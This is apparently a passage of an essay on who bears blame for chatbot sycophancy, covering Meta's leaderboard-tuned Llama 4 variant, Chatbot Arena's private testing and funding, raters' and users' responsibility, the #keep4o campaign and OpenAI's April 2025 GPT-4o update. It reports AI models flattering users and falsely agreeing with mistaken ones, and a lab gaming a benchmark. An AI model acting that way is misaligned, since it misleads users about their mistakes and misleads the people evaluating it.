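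Meta tuned the model and advertised the score, so it deserves most of the blame for misleading people. It used the word "experimental" in its announcement but didn't explain what that involved. Arena was also at fault. LMSYS had published a policy in May 2024 that limited the leaderboard to models third parties could use through a download, a programming interface or a public service. Yet Arena gave second place to a version that, according to Gizmodo, differed from the one available to users. Arena either didn't check whether the model qualified or interpreted the rule loosely.

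Arena's rules are now stricter. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a laboratory that wants a score for a model before its public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the laboratory releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Meta had entered its most ingratiating version of Maverick on the leaderboard while giving the public a plainer one. The new rule prevents a repeat of that deception but may do little about flattery, because a laboratory that tunes a model to please voters must now release that same model to everybody to keep its score.

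### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's problems went well beyond Maverick. Their study, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year, draws on about 2 million contests among 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that laboratories were testing under code names, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in the first three months of 2025. In the run-up to Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, or 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

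Arena allowed a laboratory to test many variants of a model and publish a score only for the one it released. Singh and colleagues point out that this inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each score includes some luck because it depends on a limited number of votes, so a laboratory that picks the highest score will usually pick a lucky one. The researchers tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

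Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more variants, but the first version of their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation had little to do with its leaderboard. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argued that the researchers had drawn scores at random from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on the curve's width. The researchers say they generated votes and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them. Either way, the result depends heavily on the width they assumed. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with that lead wins about 52% of the time, and the lead shrinks as new votes come in.

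Arena is probably right that luck plays only a small part. The gap between the two identical copies was within the margin of error, as Arena pointed out, and so was the gap between the two different variants. A laboratory can still pick the luckier of two such scores, but it won't keep much of an advantage once thousands of new people have voted.

The rest of Arena's defence is less reassuring. Arena says that any sizeable gain must come from a model that really is better, and that helping laboratories identify their best models "is a good thing". But the best model on Arena is the one voters like most. Suppose a laboratory makes 27 variants that are equally accurate and differ only in tone, and whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring variant would on average be about 40 points above the mean, enough to beat a typical variant 56% of the time. None of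 this advantage is luck, so more votes wouldn't remove it. If voters like flattery, the laboratory will have selected its most flattering variant, even though nobody set out to build one.

The contests also give laboratories data they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions that Arena's users had asked. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it. The model seems to have become better at Arena without becoming more knowledgeable. Arena objects that this was not a test on Arena itself, because another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers instead of human voters. The objection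 is fair, so the experiment shows at most that training on Arena's data helps a model with the kind of questions Arena's users ask.

Much of the remaining dispute is about fairness between laboratories. Singh and colleagues call private testing an "unstated policy" that favoured a few large companies. Arena replies that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. The May 2024 version describes anonymous tests with private results but doesn't mention testing many variants at once, an omission Arena promised in its reply to correct. Arena also complains that the researchers undercounted open models, which took part in 40.9% of contests by its own figures. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total.

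Cohere competes with the companies the paper says Arena favoured, and Singh and colleagues say their experience of submitting models led them to investigate. Their interest is a reason to check their numbers, as Arena did, but it doesn't affect the count of private variants, which Arena hasn't denied.

### Surge AI's check of the votes

Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes to see whether voters pick the better answer, and it disagreed with 52% of the votes. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is as big as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. It beat an answer explaining that the round pan is smaller. In another case, a voter preferred an answer that got a scene in *The Wizard of Oz* wrong.

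If this result holds generally, the votes contain practically no information about quality as Surge judges it, since a coin toss between two answers would also disagree with Surge about half the time. That is hard to reconcile with the good agreement between voters and experts that Chiang and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be that models became harder to tell apart after early 2024, and experts also disagree about close cases. But Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it treated ties. It also has an interest in the answer, because it sells carefully selected human judgments to the same laboratories, and LMArena has advertised its volunteers as "people you can't hire through labeling firms".

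Surge's two examples show that voters can miss plain errors, and other evidence supports this. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reviewer who read the votes released after the Maverick affair was baffled that people consistently preferred long answers that were often wrong. Neither Surge nor the reviewer looked for flattery, but voters who overlook a wrong cake pan will presumably also have trouble noticing when a model gives in to a mistaken user, especially when the mistake is their own.

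### Money from the laboratories

In 2024 LMSYS said that Chatbot Arena was funded only by unconditional gifts. The founders turned the project into a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the following month, according to Sacra. That September Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives laboratories and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with its voters. Constantin reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $30 million around the start of 2026 to $100 million by June. In October investors put in a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

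On a TechCrunch podcast, two of Arena's founders were asked whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. In the ordinary sense it is, because Arena earns money from companies whose models it is supposed to judge impartially. But a conflict of interest isn't misconduct, and Arena's critics haven't shown that it ever changed a score to please a customer. If all the large laboratories pay, Arena also has little to gain from favouring one over another.

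The laboratories' money could still affect how Arena deals with flattery, because it gives Arena a reason to protect the contest. Arena charges by usage, so it earns more when its customers test more. Singh and colleagues recommended that it limit each laboratory to about three private variants at a time and publish every score. Both changes might well lose it business, as might a finding that its voters reward flattery. Goedecke noticed that, fees aside, Arena has little incentive to accuse any laboratory of gaming the leaderboard, because it depends on laboratories for early access to their models. It did criticise Meta in public, but only after outsiders had exposed the Maverick switch, and several months before it had a service to sell.

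The money does seem to raise Arena's duties, partly because it can pay for research. A few students running a website on donated computing credits could reasonably say they had no time to study whether votes reward flattery, but a company that has raised $450 million, and whose product is an analysis of what people prefer, has much less of an excuse. A judge who takes the contestants' money also owes the public more openness than one who doesn't, because outsiders can no longer assume she is independent. Arena has invited people to hold it to that standard. When it took its first investment, LMArena promised it would always be "neutral, open, community-driven", and in October it added an Alignment Index to its rankings.

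### Whether Arena is only a measuring instrument

Arena bears some responsibility for how laboratories respond to its leaderboard, because it publishes the rankings they compete on, lets them test models privately and sells them evaluations. Someone who ran a weight-loss contest this way would have to consider whether it encouraged crash diets. Arena could reply that it only measures what people like and that laboratories decide what to do with the measurements. That reply would be stronger if Arena only supplied a measuring tool, as the maker of a bathroom scale does, and did not also run the competition.

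LMArena also claims credit for its influence. It tells voters that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which models laboratories release, and it presents helping models optimise for millions of people's preferences as good. These claims make it hard for LMArena to deny any part in the effects of that optimisation.

The defence is stronger as a claim about how much Arena contributes. In the best-documented case of flattery, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI relied on its own users' ratings and return visits, and neither of its published accounts mentions Arena. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users lean towards developers, and that this may produce an excess of puzzles and mathematics problems, which give a model less opportunity to flatter. A laboratory could have built a sycophantic model without ever looking at Arena. As Thompson argued about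 the excuse from alternative cause, this doesn't clear Arena of whatever it did contribute, but it is a reason to think that Arena contributed less than the laboratories did.

Arena has also never hidden that it measures preference, and it is hardly to blame if journalists and investors take "most preferred" to mean "best". But Arena goes further when it says that its leaderboard shows which models people "genuinely prefer", and a quick vote between two answers is weak evidence for that. Goedecke thinks that people who are only judging answers may be won over by a style they wouldn't tolerate while working. Willison was suspicious of the leaderboard partly because it ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, 20th. His choice doesn't prove much, but it shows that someone can choose to use a model that doesn't do well in the votes.

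Arena's best defense is its openness. Singh and colleagues took most of their 2 million contests from data that Arena had made public, and Beebom's reviewer could complain about the Maverick votes only because Arena had released them. An operator that wanted to hide what its voters reward would not have released this data. Arena also adopted some of the changes it promised. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that laboratories may test multiple variants and that Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

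Arena has been less open about the private tests. Singh and colleagues had to collect contests from the site themselves to count Meta's variants. Willison, a programmer, asked in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) for a footnote beside each top-ranked model, giving the number of variants its maker had tried and the scores of those it didn't release. Readers could then see how hard a laboratory had selected for votes, and Arena already has the numbers. Its current policy still provides for sharing the results of such tests privately with the laboratory and doesn't require anyone to publish them.

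## The view that raters and users share the blame

Laboratories and leaderboards could not select for flattery if people never favoured it. In the invented example of the user who makes a mistake, training amplified the raters' slight preference for the answer that agreed with the user. So everyone who voted for that answer helped cause the result, and could have voted for the correction instead.

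People who hold this view can still blame the laboratories, but they have to show that raters had enough control and knowledge to be at fault, which is easier to show for some raters than for others.

### What raters control

A paid annotator usually knows that her ratings will train or test a model. Her employer may not tell her which model or how much weight the laboratory will give her ratings. She chooses the winning answer, but under a guideline that someone else wrote. If the guideline asks her to reward a warm tone and she marks down every unearned compliment, her ratings will differ from her colleagues' and look like mistakes. If she refuses the work, she loses the pay, and the contractor can give the same comparisons to someone else.

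Thompson's view of limited options implies that a rater is hardly to blame for the guideline, but she can be at fault in how she applies it. If the guideline asks for accuracy and she picks the more pleasant answer without checking either one, she has done the job badly. Even then, a contractor that pays by the task gives her a reason to hurry, so whoever set the rate shares the fault.

Volunteer voters have much more freedom. A visitor to Arena chooses her own question, takes as long as she likes, needn't pick a winner, and loses nothing by leaving. Given what Arena tells voters about their influence on training, a regular voter can hardly say she didn't know her votes might matter. However, Arena asks her which answer is better and leaves her to decide what "better" means, so if she honestly reports that she liked the friendlier answer, she has done what Arena asked.

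Ordinary users have the least control over training and may know the least about it. A user can decline to rate responses without losing anything, and where a company lets people keep their conversations out of training, she can do that too if she finds the setting. But OpenAI also looks at how often people come back, and she can withhold that signal only by giving up the product. Her return is also a poor measure of whether she approves of the flattery, because she may put up with it to get help with spreadsheets.

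### Harmless torturers and harmless polluters

Any rater or user could say that one click among a million makes no difference. Philosophers usually start with Derek Parfit's discussion of this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on an instrument attached to one victim. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and thinks it absurd to conclude that they have stopped doing wrong.

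Parfit considers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that pain can worsen unnoticeably, in which case each torturer adds a great deal of suffering in total, spread over a thousand people. The other is that each belongs to a group whose members together inflict great suffering. In the book he preferred to appeal to the group, because many people doubt that unnoticeable pain is possible. But he attached the condition that each member knows what the group's acts will do and believes that enough others will join in. A user who gives a thumbs up to some kind words about her cover letter usually has neither this knowledge nor this belief.

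Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people together do, because the effects of each person's own act are enough. He also distinguished two senses of "wrong". An act is objectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given all the relevant facts, and subjectively wrong if she ought not to do it given what she has reason to believe. People are to blame for acts that are wrong in the subjective sense. Parfit's example is Hitler's parents, who would have acted wrongly in having a child if they had known what would follow. Nobody blames them, because they could not have known.

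In the same draft, Parfit says that torturers are a bad example for discussing blame, since there are other reasons to blame a torturer. He substitutes the Harmless Polluters, residents of a city like Los Angeles who each fail to repair the purifier on their car's exhaust. They are a much better match for people who rate chatbots, because neither group means any harm and each member adds a little to something that affects everybody. But unlike the drivers, who know that exhaust is dirty, a rater may see nothing wrong with the answer she prefers.

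### Whether one act might make the difference

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks the excuse fails for a simpler reason, which is that one person's act might make a difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, writes as a defender of consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken will most likely change nothing. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, for instance, the butcher orders two crates, just as he would have for 66. But if the number of buyers is an exact multiple of 25, any one of them could have spared 25 chickens by staying away. A customer who has no idea how many others will come has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position. So the expected result of her purchase is one more chicken's suffering, just as if the butcher had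 ordered a bird specially for her.

Kagan argues that the torturers' case must work the same way. The victim says he is in no pain with no switches on and in agony with all of them on. His answer must change at some point as the switches are turned on, so at least one switch must change how he feels.

Julia Nefsky replied that this was too quick. The torturers' case resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough of them does. She describes dial settings so close together that, whichever torturer's turn we take away, "the pain would be just as bad". Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that she found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was false. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post, defends the consequentialist side.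 It argues that people misdescribe these cases, and that either many acts each make a very small difference or a few trigger a large one, with much the same expected result.

The dispute about unnoticeable pain matters less for false agreement than for torture. A model either tells a mistaken user that she is right or it doesn't, and she could notice which. One vote changes the chance that she gets the wrong answer, and as Parfit observes, it is much harder to deny that a very small chance is a chance than to deny that an unnoticeable benefit is a benefit. Praise, however, comes in degrees. If a vote makes a model's compliments slightly warmer, by an amount no user could detect, Nefsky's doubts apply in full.

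### What one vote does

Suppose that a laboratory trains on a million comparisons, 550,000 of which favour agreeing with the mistaken user. As before, the base model agrees half the time and the laboratory trains at a pressure of 10, so the finished model agrees 88.15% of the time. Now one rater switches her vote from the correction to the agreeing answer. For so small a change,

rise in the rate ≈ β × (1/550,000 + 1/450,000) × rate × (1 − rate)

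which is 10 × 0.00000404 × 0.8815 × 0.1185, or about 0.0000042. The rate of agreement rises by roughly 4 in a million. If the model goes on to write a billion replies to users who have made a mistake, about 4,200 more of them will hear that they were right.

The figure assumes that the laboratory counts every vote equally, gives all agreeing answers the same reward, uses no other signal and reaches the ideal solution. With 100 million comparisons instead of one million, a single vote would account for about 42 replies. If the base model had agreed 5% of the time, the vote would account for about 8,200. If the laboratory had trained at a pressure of 1, the vote would account for 1,000, so the laboratory's choice of pressure makes the same vote do four times as much damage.

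A rater's contribution should be measured by what would change if the rater acted otherwise, which is about 4,200 replies. Dividing the total equally gives a much smaller figure. Training adds about 381 million agreeing replies in a billion, and 550,000 votes favoured agreement, so each vote's share is about 700 replies. Parfit counts this method as the first of his five mistakes. He imagines that four people are enough to save a hundred miners, and that a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If she joined the four, her share of the rescue would be twenty lives, so by this method she should let the ten die, even though the four could save the hundred without her.

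People who want to blame raters can cite the figure of 4,200 replies. Many of those replies will be trivial, but a few will concern a rash or someone's savings, and all of them result from a choice that took a few seconds. The figure also makes careful voting look worthwhile, since a rater who switches from favoring agreement to favoring correction prevents as many bad replies as the opposite switch causes.

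### Why a large effect isn't yet a fault

Kagan is cautious about what his argument shows. In a note he says only that consequentialism "condemns" acts with bad expected results, and that he has avoided calling them wrong or forbidden. Most such acts turn out to do no harm, and he leaves open what it means to condemn them.

His argument also works only if the expected harm exceeds the expected good. He stipulates this for the chickens, but it is much less clear for votes. A person who honestly reports which answer helped her more gives the laboratory useful information about clarity, tone and relevance, even if she also slightly favours answers that agree with her. She cannot easily separate the useful part of her preference from the harmful part, so if everyone who might have this bias stopped voting, the laboratory would lose the useful information too.

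The rater's ignorance matters more. Only the laboratory has the inputs to the formula that produces the figure of 4,200 replies, including the number of comparisons, the pressure and the model's starting behaviour. On Parfit's account of blame, her vote may be objectively wrong without giving us reason to blame her. If the site has told her that her vote matters, she has some reason to think so. That gives her a duty to read the answers properly, but no way of knowing that training will turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

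A rater's blame also depends on how she came to prefer the agreeing answer. If she noticed that it was false and chose it anyway because it was nicer, she is at fault, and the large expected effect makes the fault more serious. If she failed to notice, her vote looks the same in the data and has just as large an effect, but she was careless at most.

Her influence is tiny compared with the laboratory's. In the same example, raising the pressure from 1 to 10 increases the rate of agreement from 55% to 88%, which adds about 331 million agreeing replies in a billion. That is nearly 80,000 times the effect of her vote, and the people who choose the pressure can look up all the inputs.

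The calculation that a click has a large expected effect may fail for some clicks. OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update ended in a decision whether to launch, so one participant's thumbs up could affect that decision only if the result was close. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, criticises the appeal to expected results in such cases. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains, he argues partly that supply chains contain buffers, so someone who knows about them may be confident that her purchase is nowhere near a threshold. Kagan allows for this, and says that a customer who somehow knew that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken could buy one too. A participant in OpenAI's trial had no such information, but if the update won easily, her click did not affect the launch decision, whatever effect it later had as training data.

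### Whether people who click are acting together

It may be a mistake to look only at what each click does. People sometimes share responsibility for a harm because they took part in it, even if it would have happened without them. Kutz (2000) develops this idea in *Complicity*. As Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz argues against the common-sense assumption that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it and could control whether it occurred. Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, he holds that every airman who intentionally took part is accountable in some form for the firestorm.

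According to Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Kutz requires a "participatory intention", meaning an intention to do one's part in a collective project. The members' ideas of the project must also overlap enough. For example, someone who fills a bucket with water so that the group can build a sandcastle is taking part, but someone who fills it to pour over a friend's head is not.

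Annotators come closest to meeting this condition. A team that rates answers for the same assistant under the same guideline has a common task, and most of its members presumably intend to do their part. But their project is to make a useful assistant, or at least to produce the ratings the client ordered, and flattery is a by-product. Kutz describes a similar case in which two people are having a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket on it. The first did nothing wrong, but the picnic was hers too, so she may owe the gardener an apology or some help. An annotator might similarly owe something short of accepting blame, such as a frank account of what her guideline rewarded.

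Arena's voters are a mixed case. A regular who votes to help rank the models has joined a project, but a visitor who came for free answers and voted to see the models' names has not. Ordinary users hardly meet the test at all, because they don't know one another and each wants help with her own problem, such as a letter or a rash. Nefsky points out that people who drive or buy conventional coffee have no joint project either. Kutz accepts this and treats such harms separately, as the result of "the unconcerted actions of many individuals".

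A broader version of the principle could apply to more people. Lawson (2013) starts from Kutz but holds that individuals are blameworthy for a collective harm insofar as they knowingly participate in it, which seems to remove the need for a common aim. This would cover a user who understands that her thumbs up will help train the model, suspects that it rewards flattery, and clicks anyway because she enjoys being flattered. There may be a fair number of such users by now. But this principle again makes blame depend on knowledge, so it excuses everyone who thought she was only thanking the machine.

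Nefsky has a deeper objection to blaming people for taking part. She doubts that belonging to a group that causes harm gives anyone a reason to avoid an act that could play no significant role in causing it. This does little to excuse the raters in the invented example, since each of their votes raises the rate of flattery. It offers a better defense to a participant in a trial whose result was never close.

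### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Among users, the best candidates for blame are the people who demanded the return of GPT-4o in August 2025. They had used the model for months, could compare it with its replacement, and said what they wanted. After the April update, anyone who followed the news also knew of the model's reputation for flattery.

OpenAI had moved everybody to GPT-5 at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes ChatGPT's forum on Reddit filling with complaints almost immediately. OpenAI gave paying users access to the old model again within 24 hours, according to *AI model shutdowns prompt emotional responses and user protests*. Unlike people who merely click to rate responses, the campaigners also had a common aim and a name for it, #keep4o. On Kutz's account, they were taking part in a collective project and are accountable in some form for its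 foreseeable effects. The campaign made a model with a known fault available again to every paying subscriber, including some whom it might harm. It also taught laboratories that they can lose customers by making a model less agreeable.

It is less clear what the campaigners approved of. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. A study of 1,482 posts from the campaign found attachment to the model in about 27% of them and dependence on it for work in about 13%. Xu (2026), in a document that supporters of the model prepared for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware, reports that the most common reason for keeping it was a "trusted relationship", at 36% of posts. Another 18% said that the replacements had not worked. The two counts use different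 categories, and both cover only people who spoke up about the model, so neither reliably measures what users in general wanted. Still, both suggest that people mostly asked for a companion or a tool they knew. They would hardly have said they were asking for false praise, though some of what they valued may have been false praise.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing low use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The company's 0.1% usage figure understates the model's following, because only paying subscribers could choose it and most people use ChatGPT for free. Three days before the removal, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and said that OpenAI had promised plenty of notice. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched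 off ChatGPT-4o* reported that the protests continued after the removal. OpenAI's spring 2026 help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, said that the model would remain available to developers through the company's programming interface.

The campaigners can reply that their attachment made their choice less free. A person who has confided in a chatbot for a year cannot compare it impartially with an unfamiliar one, and if flattery helped create her attachment, it is part of the reason she wants to keep the model. This reply is somewhat persuasive for the people who wrote about grief, but less so for those who missed a familiar tool. Taken too far, it is condescending, since people can be attached to something and still judge it fairly.

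Users can also say that OpenAI knew far more than they did. Each user saw only her own conversations, which may have been helpful or harmless, while OpenAI could look for patterns across everyone's. A subscriber who had read the news in August 2025 knew that GPT-4o flattered people, but she could not tell how often it did so or how badly it affected others. It is hard to blame her for a risk to strangers that the company had not described.

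The most persuasive reply is that users could ask for GPT-4o or accept GPT-5, but nobody offered them a warm model that corrected their mistakes, which they might have wanted. Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that false agreement and praise are largely separate inside a model suggests that a laboratory could at least try to build one. Raters have the same problem on a smaller scale. If both answers flatter, a vote for either rewards flattery, and the laboratory learns only which kind the rater minded less. Arena's voters can mark both answers as bad, but the laboratory still doesn't learn what they would have preferred.

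## The view that no one is fully to blame

Raters, laboratories and leaderboard operators each have a partial excuse, and perhaps together these leave nobody fully to blame. The raters didn't know what training would do with their votes. Each engineer made a change that looked like an improvement. The leaderboard operators only counted votes and published the result. The flattery came from the combination, which nobody chose. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly describe harm done by AI agents as a failure that is "everyone's and no one's", but they don't accept this as an excuse.

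Philosophers call a case like this a responsibility void. The outcome is bad and several people helped bring it about, but none of them meets the conditions for blame.

### A result that every rater rejects

Pettit described the discursive dilemma, in which a group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject, even though each votes sincerely and the group follows its own rules. The usual examples are committees, but the dilemma can also arise among raters. Suppose three raters each enjoy some flattery but want the model to be frank about the subject on which a mistake would harm them most.

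| | Flattery about poems? | Flattery about quarrels? | Flattery about business plans? | Flattery about all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that follows the majority on each subject will flatter people about all three, which nobody wants. The raters can't say so, because they only compare answers to particular questions. Pettit would conclude that none of them is responsible for the result, because they all oppose it.

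How closely a model follows the majority depends on the training. Two-thirds of these raters prefer flattery on each subject, so by the formulas used earlier, a model that starts out flattering half the time will flatter 67% of the time at a pressure of 1. A user who asks one question on each subject has about a 30% chance of hearing flattery all three times. If Ada, Ben and Cleo cast the same votes but the pressure is 10, the model flatters 99.9% of the time on each subject, and the chance of flattery all three times rises to 99.7%.

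The trained model has a tendency that none of the raters has. Humphreys (2025), in the talk *Human-in-the-feedback-loop* at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's 2025 conference, asks whether combining people's preferences in training can produce a collective epistemic vice. An epistemic vice is a trait that gets in the way of knowledge, such as gullibility or closed-mindedness. Humphreys doesn't treat the model as an agent, and asks whether a harmful trait that comes from a collective process could be a vice without belonging to any agent.

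Whether the habit of flattery is a vice depends on what makes a trait a vice. If any trait that regularly gets in the way of knowledge is one, the model has a vice, because it tells mistaken people that they are right. If a vice requires caring too little about the truth, it is doubtful that the raters or the model have one. The raters do care about the truth where it matters to them, and the model may not care about anything. Calling the vice collective is also odd. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes diffuse collectives from those with a common goal and those that are agents, and raters are about as diffuse as a collective can be. Even if the habit is a vice, we still have to ask who is to blame for it.

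### When a void is possible

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, give a stricter test. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

- She can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- Her conduct helped cause the outcome, meaning that it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce it.
- She had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to contribute.

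There is a responsibility void if nobody meets all three conditions. The third requires only that a person could have done more to avoid contributing to the outcome, not that they could have prevented it.

By this test, the discursive dilemma need not produce a void. Ada could have voted against flattery on every subject, which would have made the model less likely to flatter people about everything. Pettit finds a void only by assuming that Ada must not vote against her real opinion. Braham and van Hees call this a normative void because it depends on a moral rule against insincere voting. They reject the rule for committees, where members often vote with the final result in mind.

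Their argument is convincing for a committee member, who knows how the votes will combine, but less so for Ada. The laboratory has asked her which answer she prefers, and she doesn't know what Ben and Cleo are saying. If all raters voted according to their guesses about how training would turn out, the laboratory would learn much less about what they liked. So a normative void is more plausible among raters than in most committees.

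The second kind of void is epistemic. Each person has a justified but false belief that leads her to assign zero probability to the circumstances in which acting differently would have helped. In their 2011 paper *Responsibility Voids*, Braham and van Hees thought this too peculiar to worry about, but by 2018 they admitted that their reassurances were not very convincing in settings other than committees.

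"No chance at all" is a demanding standard. An engineer who thinks there is a 1% chance that her change will make the model flatter people can reduce the risk by leaving the change out. She may still be right to include it, since it may be useful. Braham and van Hees assume for simplicity that every available alternative is reasonable, but people in a real laboratory often disagree about whether an alternative is reasonable.

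Bad coordination can also leave no one responsible for an outcome. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, so each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and they guess differently. Each is responsible for going where she went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because going to the other place would have been no more likely to work. Two teams at a laboratory could be in the same position if each had to choose how to score feedback and the model went wrong only when their choices differed, although they could ask each other because they work for the same company.

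A void is easy to confuse with what Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They imagine a hiring committee whose votes are tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie until the chair votes for Ben. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man, and the reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

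Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never leaves a void and gives no single person the power to dictate the outcome, it must sometimes fragment responsibility. A fragmented case can look like a void from outside, since most of the people involved can truthfully say that they aren't responsible for the whole outcome.

### Machines that learn while people use them

A responsibility void comes from how several people's choices combine. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a different problem, which could arise even if one person had built the machine alone. We normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does, or the manufacturer if the machine is faulty. Matthias argues that if a machine changes its own rules during use, neither has enough control over it to be held responsible.

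One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep the average wait to a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to learn.

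The April 2025 version of GPT-4o doesn't fit this description well. It learned to flatter during training, before its release, and OpenAI could test the finished model for as long as it liked. Matthias calls neural networks black boxes because engineers can't see directly what a network has learned, but he accepts that they can give it test inputs and see how it responds. Such tests are enough to detect flattery. OpenAI also decides when to train on people's feedback and whether to release the result. A chatbot that retrained itself after every thumbs up, with nobody checking, would be much more like the lift.

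ChatGPT's memory is a better example of the gap, because it adapts to each user after release. OpenAI says memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, and it presumably could not have predicted which users this would affect. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts at all if it doesn't properly advertise the danger. OpenAI could similarly be to blame for releasing memory without a warning if it knew of the problem, even though it could not foresee what the chatbot would say to any particular user.

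### The April 2025 update, decision by decision

OpenAI's statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually" is the best evidence for a responsibility void, at least in training. The engineers who supplied fresher data are the clearest case, since they had no reason to expect flattery. Those who worked on memory may not even meet the causal condition, since OpenAI has no evidence that memory makes its models more sycophantic in general. Nothing connects Arena to the update. The users who clicked thumbs up did contribute, but they didn't know about the new reward signal.

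Whoever added the thumbs-up signal is harder to excuse. Staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, so this person could hardly have thought it impossible. She may have expected the main reward signal to limit it, or relied on a colleague to examine the combined model. Relying on colleagues is reasonable in a company that divides up its work, provided that someone is actually examining the model.

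OpenAI's choice of tests is the most puzzling part. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, which are closely related to flattery, but had not made this research part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Perhaps the researchers assumed that the release team would ask for their tests, and the release team assumed that the researchers would offer them. That would resemble the case of the friends who failed to meet, except that the two groups at OpenAI could have talked to each other.

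The launch was not a responsibility void, because whoever approved it knew of the testers' doubts and could have waited. That meets the third condition even if she didn't know what the fault was. If several people approved the launch together, the same applies to each of them who could have objected. Like the chair of the hiring committee, they decided on the whole package, whereas the engineers had only supplied parts of it.

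The view that no one is fully to blame is much less plausible for models that laboratories build now. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog, quotes a July 2026 letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. Meng wrote in hindsight, so the letter doesn't show what an engineer could have predicted in early 2025. But an engineer who adds a similar training signal today can't reasonably believe that it carries no risk of flattery.

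Even if there was no void, the blame may seem too small for the harm. Da Silva (2024) discusses this shortfall in *Responsibility Gaps*. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, there were people to blame, but on leading theories their combined responsibility doesn't seem to cover all the damage. At OpenAI, someone gave too little weight to a warning, and a product with 500 million weekly users became more sycophantic. It would be harsh to blame that person in proportion to the number of users.

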